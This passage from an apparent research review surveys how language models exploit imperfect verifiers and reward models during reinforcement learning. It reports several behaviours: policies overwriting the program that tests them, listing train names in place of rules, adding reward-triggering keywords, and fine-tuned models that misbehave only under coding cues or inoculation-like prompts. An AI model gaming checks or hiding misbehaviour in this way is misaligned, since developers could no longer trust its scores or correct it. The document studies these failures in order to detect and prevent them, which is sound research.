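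Writing rubrics with the help of reference answers also improved the trained policies, which scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them. A judge's accuracy on a standard test is an imperfect guide to its value in training. One judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models but produced better policies.

A remedy can also appear to reduce exploitation just because it slows training. To check for this, *Rubric Dropout* tracks both the reward on the training tasks and the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores on unfamiliar tasks. A smaller gap is convincing evidence of less exploitation only if the policy has learned as much from the training tasks as it would have without the remedy.

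### When exploitation spreads to other behaviour

The exploits described so far produce bad answers to training tasks, but exploitation may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Wang and colleagues review evidence that models that learn simple shortcuts can go on to deceive people or manipulate the systems that oversee them.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in the setting of Anthropic's production training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found a model that, after later RLHF, behaved well in some contexts but still misbehaved in others. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested *inoculation prompting*, which changes the training instructions to say, for example, that exploiting the tests is allowed on coding tasks. The idea is that an assistant which exploits a test with permission is not learning to break rules. Anthropic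 has used the method in production training with verifiable rewards.

Dubiński and colleagues tested how well such remedies work. Earlier work had found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o seemed safe, giving misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of general questions even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when the prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

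Models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations similarly passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from coding. Inoculation prompting also removed the misbehaviour from standard tests, but prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could bring it back, even if they had the opposite meaning. This effect was weaker but still present when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

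These experiments used supervised training on deliberately bad examples, so the rates may differ for models that discover exploits through reinforcement learning on an imperfect score. The results still show that a developer who finds exploitation during training should test the final model on prompts that resemble the exploited tasks, as well as on general questions.

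## Do programs that check answers prevent exploitation?

Learned reward models and judges make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit during training. A program that compares an answer with a known result or runs it against tests applies the same rule every time, so many developers expected such programs to end reward hacking. In a survey discussed in *Checking the Checkers*, Srivastava and Aggarwal argued that a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

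A program that checks answers prevents exploitation only if it accepts exactly the right answers. The score then equals the target, so the policy can raise it only by giving more right answers. If the program accepts a wrong answer, its consistency becomes a weakness, because it rewards that answer every time the policy gives it.

A *false acceptance* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false rejection* is a right answer that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* collects measurements of both. Programs that compare mathematical answers mostly make false rejections. At least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of right answers, and only 35% to 58% of right answers to general science questions. Tests for code mostly make false acceptances, since a few tests can't cover every input. In one audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software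 faults, repeated attempts produced a wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

A false rejection withholds reward from a right answer, which slows learning, but the policy can sometimes recover by changing how it formats its answers. A false acceptance rewards a wrong answer, so the policy can earn full reward without learning the task.

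### Errors inherited in proportion

Suppose 20% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are correct and accepted, 5% are wrong but accepted, and 75% are rejected. Because the reward is 1 for every accepted answer and 0 for the rest, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
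|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Best at $\beta$ = 1 | 38.0% | 9.5% | 52.5% |
| Best at $\beta$ = 0.5 | 56.9% | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Best at $\beta$ = 0.1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | under 0.1% |

The ratio of correct to wrong answers among those accepted stays at four to one. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy's answers approach 80% correct and 20% wrong. Training has quadrupled accuracy, but the score is now 20 points higher than accuracy, up from 5.

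In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) describe RLVR at this optimum as a filter. It removes rejected answers and leaves the mix of accepted ones unchanged, so the trained policy's errors come from the model it started from.

The ratio of correct to wrong accepted answers stays fixed for each prompt, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong can still rise across prompts. Suppose the policy answers one prompt correctly 40% of the time and never gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. On a second prompt, it is correct 1% of the time and gives an accepted wrong answer 4% of the time. Over both prompts, 9% of accepted answers are wrong. In the limit, all answers to the first prompt are correct and 80% of answers to the second are wrong, so 40% of all accepted answers are wrong. A developer who saw only the overall figure might conclude that the policy had learned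 to cheat, when training had only made its answers to the second prompt pass the verifier more often.

False rejections also lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the verifier in the table rejected half of the correct answers because of their notation, accepted correct answers would make up 10% of all answers and accepted wrong ones 5%, so the limit would fall from 80% correct to 67%.

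### How shared parameters break the proportion

This calculation treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. An update that makes a wrong answer more likely on one prompt can therefore make it more likely on others.

Li and colleagues work out which way this pushes. Suppose the verifier accepts a share $V$ of the policy's answers to each prompt, and that training compares each reward with this average. A wrong answer then has an advantage of $1-V$ on a prompt where the verifier accepts it and $-V$ on a prompt where the verifier rejects it. If the verifier accepts it on a share $u$ of prompts, and the policy gives it equally often on all of them, the average push is

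$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

When the policy's pass rate $V$ is 60%, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on 80% of prompts gets a push of +0.2, and one that it accepts on 10% gets −0.5. Since $V$ rises during training, an error can become more common early on and then rarer once $V$ exceeds the rate at which the verifier accepts it. The actual push also depends on which prompts the policy gives the wrong answer to, and on how strongly an update for one prompt affects the policy's answers to others.

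The researchers tested this on 64 multiplication problems with digits from 2 to 9. The model had about 100,000 parameters and 100 possible answers, so they could compute the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the number of false acceptances the same. At the start, the model was right 44% of the time, and about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong.

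When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When it accepted one wrong answer on all 64 problems, that share rose from 13% to 16.0%, and accuracy ended at 84.0%. The rise is within the margin of error, but training used a cautious step size with Adam, a common optimisation algorithm. Under GRPO, the share rose by 66 percentage points. Under plain gradient descent, every accepted answer was that wrong answer by the end, and accuracy fell to zero.

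To test whether sharing one model across problems was the cause, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy. The number of problems with the same wrong answer then made almost no difference, and accuracy was 95.9% even when the checker accepted the same wrong answer for every problem.

The results also depend on the step size. With Adam's two largest step sizes, even errors that worked on only one problem became more common. A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model, including its errors, so it doesn't always help. When each error worked on only one problem, raising the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ to 0.3 stopped training from suppressing the errors and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

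These are planted errors in a tiny model. Li and colleagues offer their account only as a hypothesis about why studies of real language models disagree, and they haven't measured how widely errors repeat across prompts in those studies.

### Weak tests for code

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested errors that arose naturally. The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, for which another project had generated about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of the problems, rewarding it in some runs for passing the original tests and in others for passing the extra ones. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps and used the extra tests to score all the results on new problems. Zhang registered the main comparison before collecting the data, so it could not be chosen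 afterwards for giving the most striking result.

The weak tests did almost no harm to performance on new problems. Models trained with the extra tests did 0.20 percentage points better than those trained with the weak tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. But the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. About 48% had genuine bugs (interval 36% to 61%). The rest weren't verifiably wrong, so a stricter test suite can reject good code. In two other families of small models, 45% and 63% of such programs had genuine bugs.

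The trained models seem to have inherited their wrong programs from the untrained models, which already wrote the same ones. Wrong programs reached their long-run share of rewards within the first few steps, and that share didn't grow even when training continued for twice as long. Each bug also fitted only one problem, so the policy had no general trick to learn. However, the findings about mechanism were exploratory and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models or longer training might behave differently.

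### Shortcuts in logic puzzles

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles that describe a set of trains and state which ones go east. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right label for each listed train, so a model can pass every puzzle by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

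To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked the same response again. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, whereas a list of names fails. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the renamed one. The table covers 1,000 puzzles, 250 of them in the hardest group.

| Model | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
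|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Some shortcuts were plain lists of trains. Others were lists disguised as rules, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1".

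Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the models trained without RLVR took shortcuts, but neither did OLMo-3 32B, which was trained with it. They also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo-3.1 had more RLVR training than OLMo-3 and took 13 shortcuts, which suggests that longer training matters, though 13 is a small number.

The training experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. It compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, each trained for about 500 steps, one with the original check as the reward and the other with the renamed check. In the run with the original check, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The score on the original check then kept climbing while the score on the renamed check stopped improving, ending about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run with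 the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind, but the results show that a model can learn a shortcut from an incomplete check, and that closing the loophole can prevent this.

Some policies can also alter the verifier. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which models could overwrite the program that tested their answers. The researchers trained six models to imitate worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without the examples also learned to cheat. A small tendency to cheat, learned from examples, can therefore grow into a policy's main behaviour, though this didn't happen in most of the models.

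### Which errors a policy learns to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built several kinds of error into a verifier for decimal arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, and tracked true accuracy with a separate, exact verifier.

| Error in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
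|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The false rejections did little lasting damage because the policy stopped using the rejected format. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all the rewards in a group were then equal, so GRPO-style training had little to learn from.

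The two keywords gave different results because the policy learned a way of answering along with each word. With "Certainly", it added the word to an otherwise normal calculation. With "python", it wrote code and then made up the code's output, giving −33.054 for the example instead of 79.637. According to *Checking the Checkers*, final accuracy was 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with an exact verifier.

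The loss of accuracy depended on how much reward a behaviour brought and how often the policy already showed it. The number of wrong answers the verifier accepted at the start didn't predict the loss, and accuracy collapsed in some runs where that number was very low. When a keyword earned the false reward only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it.

### Why moderate noise can do little harm

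Other experiments suggest that verifier errors hardly matter. Most of them use random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is right.

Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 20% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 20% of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. Right answers still earn more, but the difference has shrunk from 1 to

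$$J = 1 - 0.2 - 0.2 = 0.6$$

$J$ is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified model of training that wrong answers eventually disappear whenever $J$ is positive, though more slowly when $J$ is small. The policy learns nothing when $J$ is zero and gets worse when $J$ is negative.

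Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors on the same MBPP problems that Zhang used. In their main experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and, with probability $p$, reversed every test result for a whole group of answers, drawing the errors afresh each time a problem came up. Without errors, the model's average late in training was 0.890 on new problems, where 1 means passing every test. With $p$ at up to 20%, the average stayed within one percentage point of that, although the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a larger loss is possible. The average was 2.0 points lower at 30% and fell substantially at 40%.

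Reversing a whole group is a mild kind of error. It changes the sign of every advantage in the group but keeps their sizes. Over many groups, the average advantage is the correct one multiplied by

$$(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$$

which is 0.6 when $p$ is 20%. Reversing individual answers does more damage, because it changes how answers in the same group compare. At 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals and 0.891 with whole-group reversals, compared with 0.900 without errors.

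Errors from a real judge can be worse still. When Plesner and colleagues had language models predict test results instead of running the tests, training reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each figure comes from a single run, and the judges differed in how often they erred and in the kinds of errors they made.

These studies disagree mainly because they involve different kinds of errors. Random errors that change on every attempt largely average out, and the policy can't increase its reward by writing differently. The errors in the logic puzzles and the keyword experiments were persistent, so the policy could exploit them. But Zhang's experiment shows that a persistent error isn't necessarily harmful. An error is most dangerous when it gives a reward every time, works on many prompts, and rewards a behaviour that the policy can already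 produce at least occasionally.

Models also differ in how much random error they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4.

### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

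Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared several faulty verifiers on a task where they could compute the true score exactly. The task was to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action. Each case had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, which gave 124,416 possible cases. For any decision, an exact program could find every smallest set of features enough to settle it. The true score rewarded an explanation for citing the features that mattered and no others.

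A 4-billion-parameter model was trained for 150 steps with each verifier. The exact program also scored every answer, but its scores were not used in training. The model's average true score was 0.73 at the start. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough | 0.67, 0.64 |
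| Checks only that the important features appear | 0.69 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.71 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.82 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language-model judge | 0.87 |

The second and third verifiers don't penalise unnecessary features, so the policy learned to cite more of them. In one example it cited eight features when three determined the decision. With the verifier that checked only the decision, almost every answer already stated the right one, so all the rewards in a group were equal and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

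Random errors did more harm here than in Plesner and colleagues' main experiments. A 15% error rate for each of ten features leaves only 20% of explanations free of errors, so here again an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to single features or whole explanations.

Before training, the researchers also measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. Call this share $s$, and let $w$ be the share of training steps that had any effect. The true score lost, compared with exact training, was roughly

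$$1.81\,s\,w \;\text{ if the verifier scored too high on average,} \qquad 0.77\,s\,w \;\text{ if it scored too low}$$

If a verifier ranks 10% of pairs wrongly and every step has an effect, the loss is about 0.18 when it scores too high and 0.08 when it scores too low. Scoring too high is about 2.3 times as damaging. A likely reason is that it rewards bad behaviour that the policy can adopt, whereas scoring too low mostly wastes good examples.

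When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and models, the result had the same direction but a different size. The ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. Checking only that the cited features were enough caused a drop of 0.02 to 0.10 in the repeated runs, compared with 0.22 originally, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. They recommend erring towards rejection if a developer has to choose. Evidence from random errors is mixed. In Rad and colleagues' code experiments, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same value of $J$, but another study that Arunkumar and colleagues cite found false rejections more damaging on school mathematics.

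Correcting false rejections can also take little extra training time. *Checking the Checkers* describes TinyV, a method in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecks only the answers that the main program rejects. It raised results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. But a second check can introduce false acceptances, and how often TinyV does so is unreported.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

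Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when false acceptances make a policy less accurate. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is $p(1-q)$. Reward rises with $p$, so correctness falls during training if $q$ rises fast enough to outweigh the gain:

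$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

Suppose the share of answers that the program accepts rises from 50% to 60%. If 20% of accepted answers are wrong both before and after, the share of all answers that are accepted and correct rises from 40% to 48%. If the wrong share of accepted answers instead grows from 20% to 40%, that figure falls from 40% to 36%, even though the reward is the same in both cases.

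Moya and colleagues identify two forces that change $q$, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. One reinforces itself, because accepted errors contribute more to each update as they become more common. The other depends on what the answers have in common. The change that makes the policy favour correct answers over rejected ones may also help accepted errors, perhaps even more than it helps correct answers. It can also work against accepted errors, so $q$ doesn't always grow. In a simple simulation, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when half were.

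A developer can't detect wrongly accepted answers from the training record alone. Suppose the same verifier is used in two situations, one where every answer it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. It gives the same rewards in both, so the policy receives the same updates and produces the same answers, apart from random variation. Any alarm based only on the record would go off equally often in both. Moya and colleagues also prove that no method limited to the record, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without the risk of losing correct answers.

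The proof doesn't cover a monitor with its own knowledge of the task. Helff and colleagues' renaming test works because it uses the fact that a real rule shouldn't depend on a train's name. A person who reads a sample of accepted answers also adds information the verifier doesn't have.

### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues use such checks, which they call audits, to correct the training itself. An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is really correct. The obvious correction is to make the audited errors less likely, but this may also make correct answers less likely, since both depend on the same parameters. They therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. If $g$ is the direction in which acceptance rises fastest and $h$ is the direction in which audited errors grow fastest, the correction is

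$$-\lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{g \cdot g}\,g\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Acceptance then keeps rising at the same rate as before. Since every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, any probability that the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

The researchers tested the method on a 500-million-parameter Qwen model. The model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint in which only the last two digits were right, so a policy could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and answers it rejected. The table shows averages over five runs.

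| Training | Correct answers on new prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| GRPO, auditing every accepted answer | 97.2% |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |

With GRPO alone, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, so its reward gave no hint that almost all of them were wrong.

A quarter of the audits may have been enough because copying the hint was the main way to cheat, and correcting it on some prompts would discourage it on others. Scattered errors, like the bugs in Zhang's experiment, might need much wider audit coverage. The mathematical guarantee is also narrower than the experiment, because it requires audits that cover every accepted error, a correction strong enough to overcome the verifier's push towards errors, and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer.

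Using an exact verifier only occasionally is less effective. In *Checking the Checkers*, Egashira and colleagues report that when they used one every ten steps, policies that would have stopped improving too early eventually learned the task. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every two steps, and even then the policy kept producing the keyword.

Developers can also audit a verifier before training begins. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra tests. Training later rewarded such programs mostly on the problems with the highest counts (rank correlation 0.80). Repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems removed about half of these rewards.

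Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments suggest that verifier errors affecting many problems should be repaired first. They compared two repairs that removed the same number of false acceptances. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that it accepted on only one problem each. Accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. With a larger step size, the difference grew to 38 percentage points. The verifier's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so it did not show that one repair had worked much better than the other.

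## What shows that the target itself has improved?

Researchers can't detect errors in a training score from the score alone, so they usually judge a method by a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that supplied no rewards during training. A better benchmark result is stronger evidence than a rising reward, but it doesn't show that the model learned the target from the reward. Training also changes how a model formats its answers and which of its existing habits it relies on, and either change can raise accuracy. The model may also have seen the test questions before fine-tuning.

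### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced a verifier's reward with signals that contained little or no information about the right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 16 answers per problem and using no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

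| An answer earned a reward of 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| It was correct | 29.1 |
| It matched the starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| It matched a wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 |
| A virtual coin came up heads | 21.4 |
| It contained a boxed expression, right or wrong | 13.8 |

On AIME 2024, rewarding correct answers added 15.3 points. Rewarding answers at random, rewarding wrong answers and rewarding boxed expressions each added about 10. With random rewards, the model gained 15 to 20 points on MATH-500 whether an answer had a 70% or a 0.1% chance of a reward, although the speed varied. When no answer earned a reward, training did not change the model, because every advantage was zero.

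The researchers repeated the experiment on nine other models. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less from random rewards, and only after 100 steps. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Two OLMo2 models made large gains only with correct rewards, while random or incorrect rewards either helped the Llama models little or made them worse. Two published methods that train with very little supervision also worked on Qwen models but seldom on the others.

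### How noise can help

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python and then predicts the output without running it. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share containing Python to about 95%.

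To test whether the habit of solving problems in Python was a cause, the researchers made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, so the habit helps only models that are good at it.

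They also tried withholding the reward from any answer that contained Python. The reward for boxed expressions then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But the reward for wrong answers still produced its full gain on MATH-500 and a smaller gain on harder tests, so code reasoning can't be the only cause. One OLMo2 model used Python in 98% of its answers and did much worse with it than without it. Both rewards had made this model worse, but once answers with Python earned nothing, the reward for boxed expressions raised its accuracy by 8.9 points and the reward for wrong answers raised it by 5.5.

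Wrong answers may help because many are close to the right one, so the reasoning behind them is mostly sound. Some may in fact be correct. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study that built labels from a model's wrong answers and found that 16.4% of them were correct. Training only on such labels led to a score 9.0 points lower on MATH-500.

Improvement from coin-toss rewards needs another explanation. GRPO compares rewards within a group of answers, so random rewards raise an answer's probability as often as they lower it, and these effects cancel on average. Rewarding many correct answers doesn't explain the improvement, because just as many correct answers are penalised.

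Shao and colleagues found that clipping upsets this balance. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than 20%, GRPO discards updates that would move it further in that direction but still applies updates that would move it back.

| Starting probability of a token | Lower limit | Upper limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 2.4% | Clipping resists a rise as well as a fall |
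| 85% | 68% | 102% | Clipping resists only a fall |

Because no probability can reach 102%, clipping never limits increases in the likely token's probability, and the token becomes more likely on balance. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes writing Python.

Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement over 650 steps, and the average token probability stayed about the same. Some of these runs still improved by chance, so clipping may not be the whole cause. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues made clipping their main explanation and added that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a related account, in which clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how widely the policy spreads its probability over tokens.

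### A starting score that was too low

Part of the measured gain may come from underestimating the starting model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that replacing the default prompt with irrelevant placeholder text raised its MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, almost as much as random rewards did.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a similar problem with the chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message starts and ends. Qwen's base models had never trained on it, and adding it sharply lowered their accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the level it reached without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before anyone claims better reasoning, the trained model should at least beat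 the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which require no training.

### Questions that the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's pre-training text included benchmark questions and their solutions, a problem known as contamination. To test this, they showed each model the first 60% of each question and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word.

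| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (an American mathematics competition) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, more than the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues measured with complete questions and the default prompt. On LiveMathBench, which was new, it answered 2% of the truncated questions correctly.

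To get questions that no model could have seen, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions with a chosen number of steps. The answers are often long decimals, so a reward for exact matches would almost always be zero. They used a graded reward instead. If $v$ is the correct value and $\hat v$ the model's answer, the reward is

$$1 - 0.5\,\min\big(|\hat v - v|,\,1\big) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|\hat v - v|}{|v|},\,1\right)$$

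apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 10.1 when the correct value is 10 earns 0.945, and an answer of 11 earns 0.45.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step expressions and once with ten-step ones. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily, and its average reward passed the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. The small improvements on five-step expressions, which they attribute to the model learning the answer format, faded at ten steps. When they reversed the reward, so that better answers earned less, performance quickly collapsed.

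Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason random rewards seemed to work. In their account, clipping also contributes, because it strengthens very likely tokens and a memorised solution consists of such tokens. In the ten-step problems, a typical token had a probability of about 50%, so clipping limited both increases and decreases in its probability.

The arithmetic experiment doesn't isolate the effect of contamination, though, because evaluating a long expression is a different task from solving a competition problem, and writing Python may help less with evaluating expressions. AIME is a closer comparison, since the 2025 questions are of the same kind as the 2024 ones but appeared after the models' training data ended. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the random, incorrect and format rewards raised the AIME 2024 score by about 10 points. On AIME 2025, correct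 rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This suggests that contamination explains a large part of the effect, but each year's test has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

Memorised answers can't explain everything either. Shao and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in familiar questions change, which requires it to have learned a method. However, it stopped using Python when the wording changed. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the model involved in a switch from reasoning to recall. It treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, but the model may have solved some of these by a better method.

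### Labels from the model's own majority

The reward for matching the most common answer did almost as well as the correct reward. Developers can use it when they have questions but no answers. Some apply it to the same questions they want the model to solve, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. The most common answer can be wrong, and in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out when to trust it.

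Majority-vote labels can be wrong for two reasons. In a small sample, the most common answer may not be the one the model gives most often in the long run, and taking more samples fixes this. The model's usual answer may also be wrong, in which case more samples only make the wrong label more likely to be chosen. The table shows how often the majority is wrong for a question with two possible answers.

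| Number of samples | Model is right 60% of the time | Model is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 33 | 12% | 88% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

In general, with $m$ samples and a probability $p$ of a right answer, the chance that the sample's majority differs from the model's usual answer is at most

$$e^{-2m(p-1/2)^2}$$

The labels are therefore reliable on questions that the model already answers correctly well over half the time. A strong majority vote doesn't show that the model is right, because it can give the same wrong answer consistently, so a developer needs some outside source of answers to check against.

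The training score is particularly misleading when it measures how often a model agrees with its own majority answer. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time on half of them and 40% of the time on the other half. Its accuracy is 50%, and it agrees with its own majority answer 60% of the time. If training makes it always give its usual answer, agreement rises to 100%, but accuracy stays at 50% because the model now gets the first half right every time and the second half wrong every time.

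Wang and colleagues tested several versions of the method on five models and six benchmarks. Their own version uses DPO and makes smaller updates on questions with weak majorities. It also saves a question's answers when they all agree, and trains on the saved answers if a later majority contradicts them. The table shows accuracy on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary majority-vote training | Wang and colleagues' version |
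|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.5% | 10.9% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.5% | Training collapsed | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.6% | 46.0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 55.2% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4% | 76.1% | 77.2% |

The ordinary method helped the two strongest models and harmed the three weakest, as expected if weaker models' majority answers are wrong more often. But the new version helped all five, even though it can't correct a wrong majority, so unstable training must account for some of the harm. The new version matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

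Both methods trained on the test questions, without their answers. That suits a developer who only wants those questions solved, but higher scores on them don't show that the model would do better on new questions. Qwen2.5 had also partly memorised two of the benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC.

### When cheating counts as success

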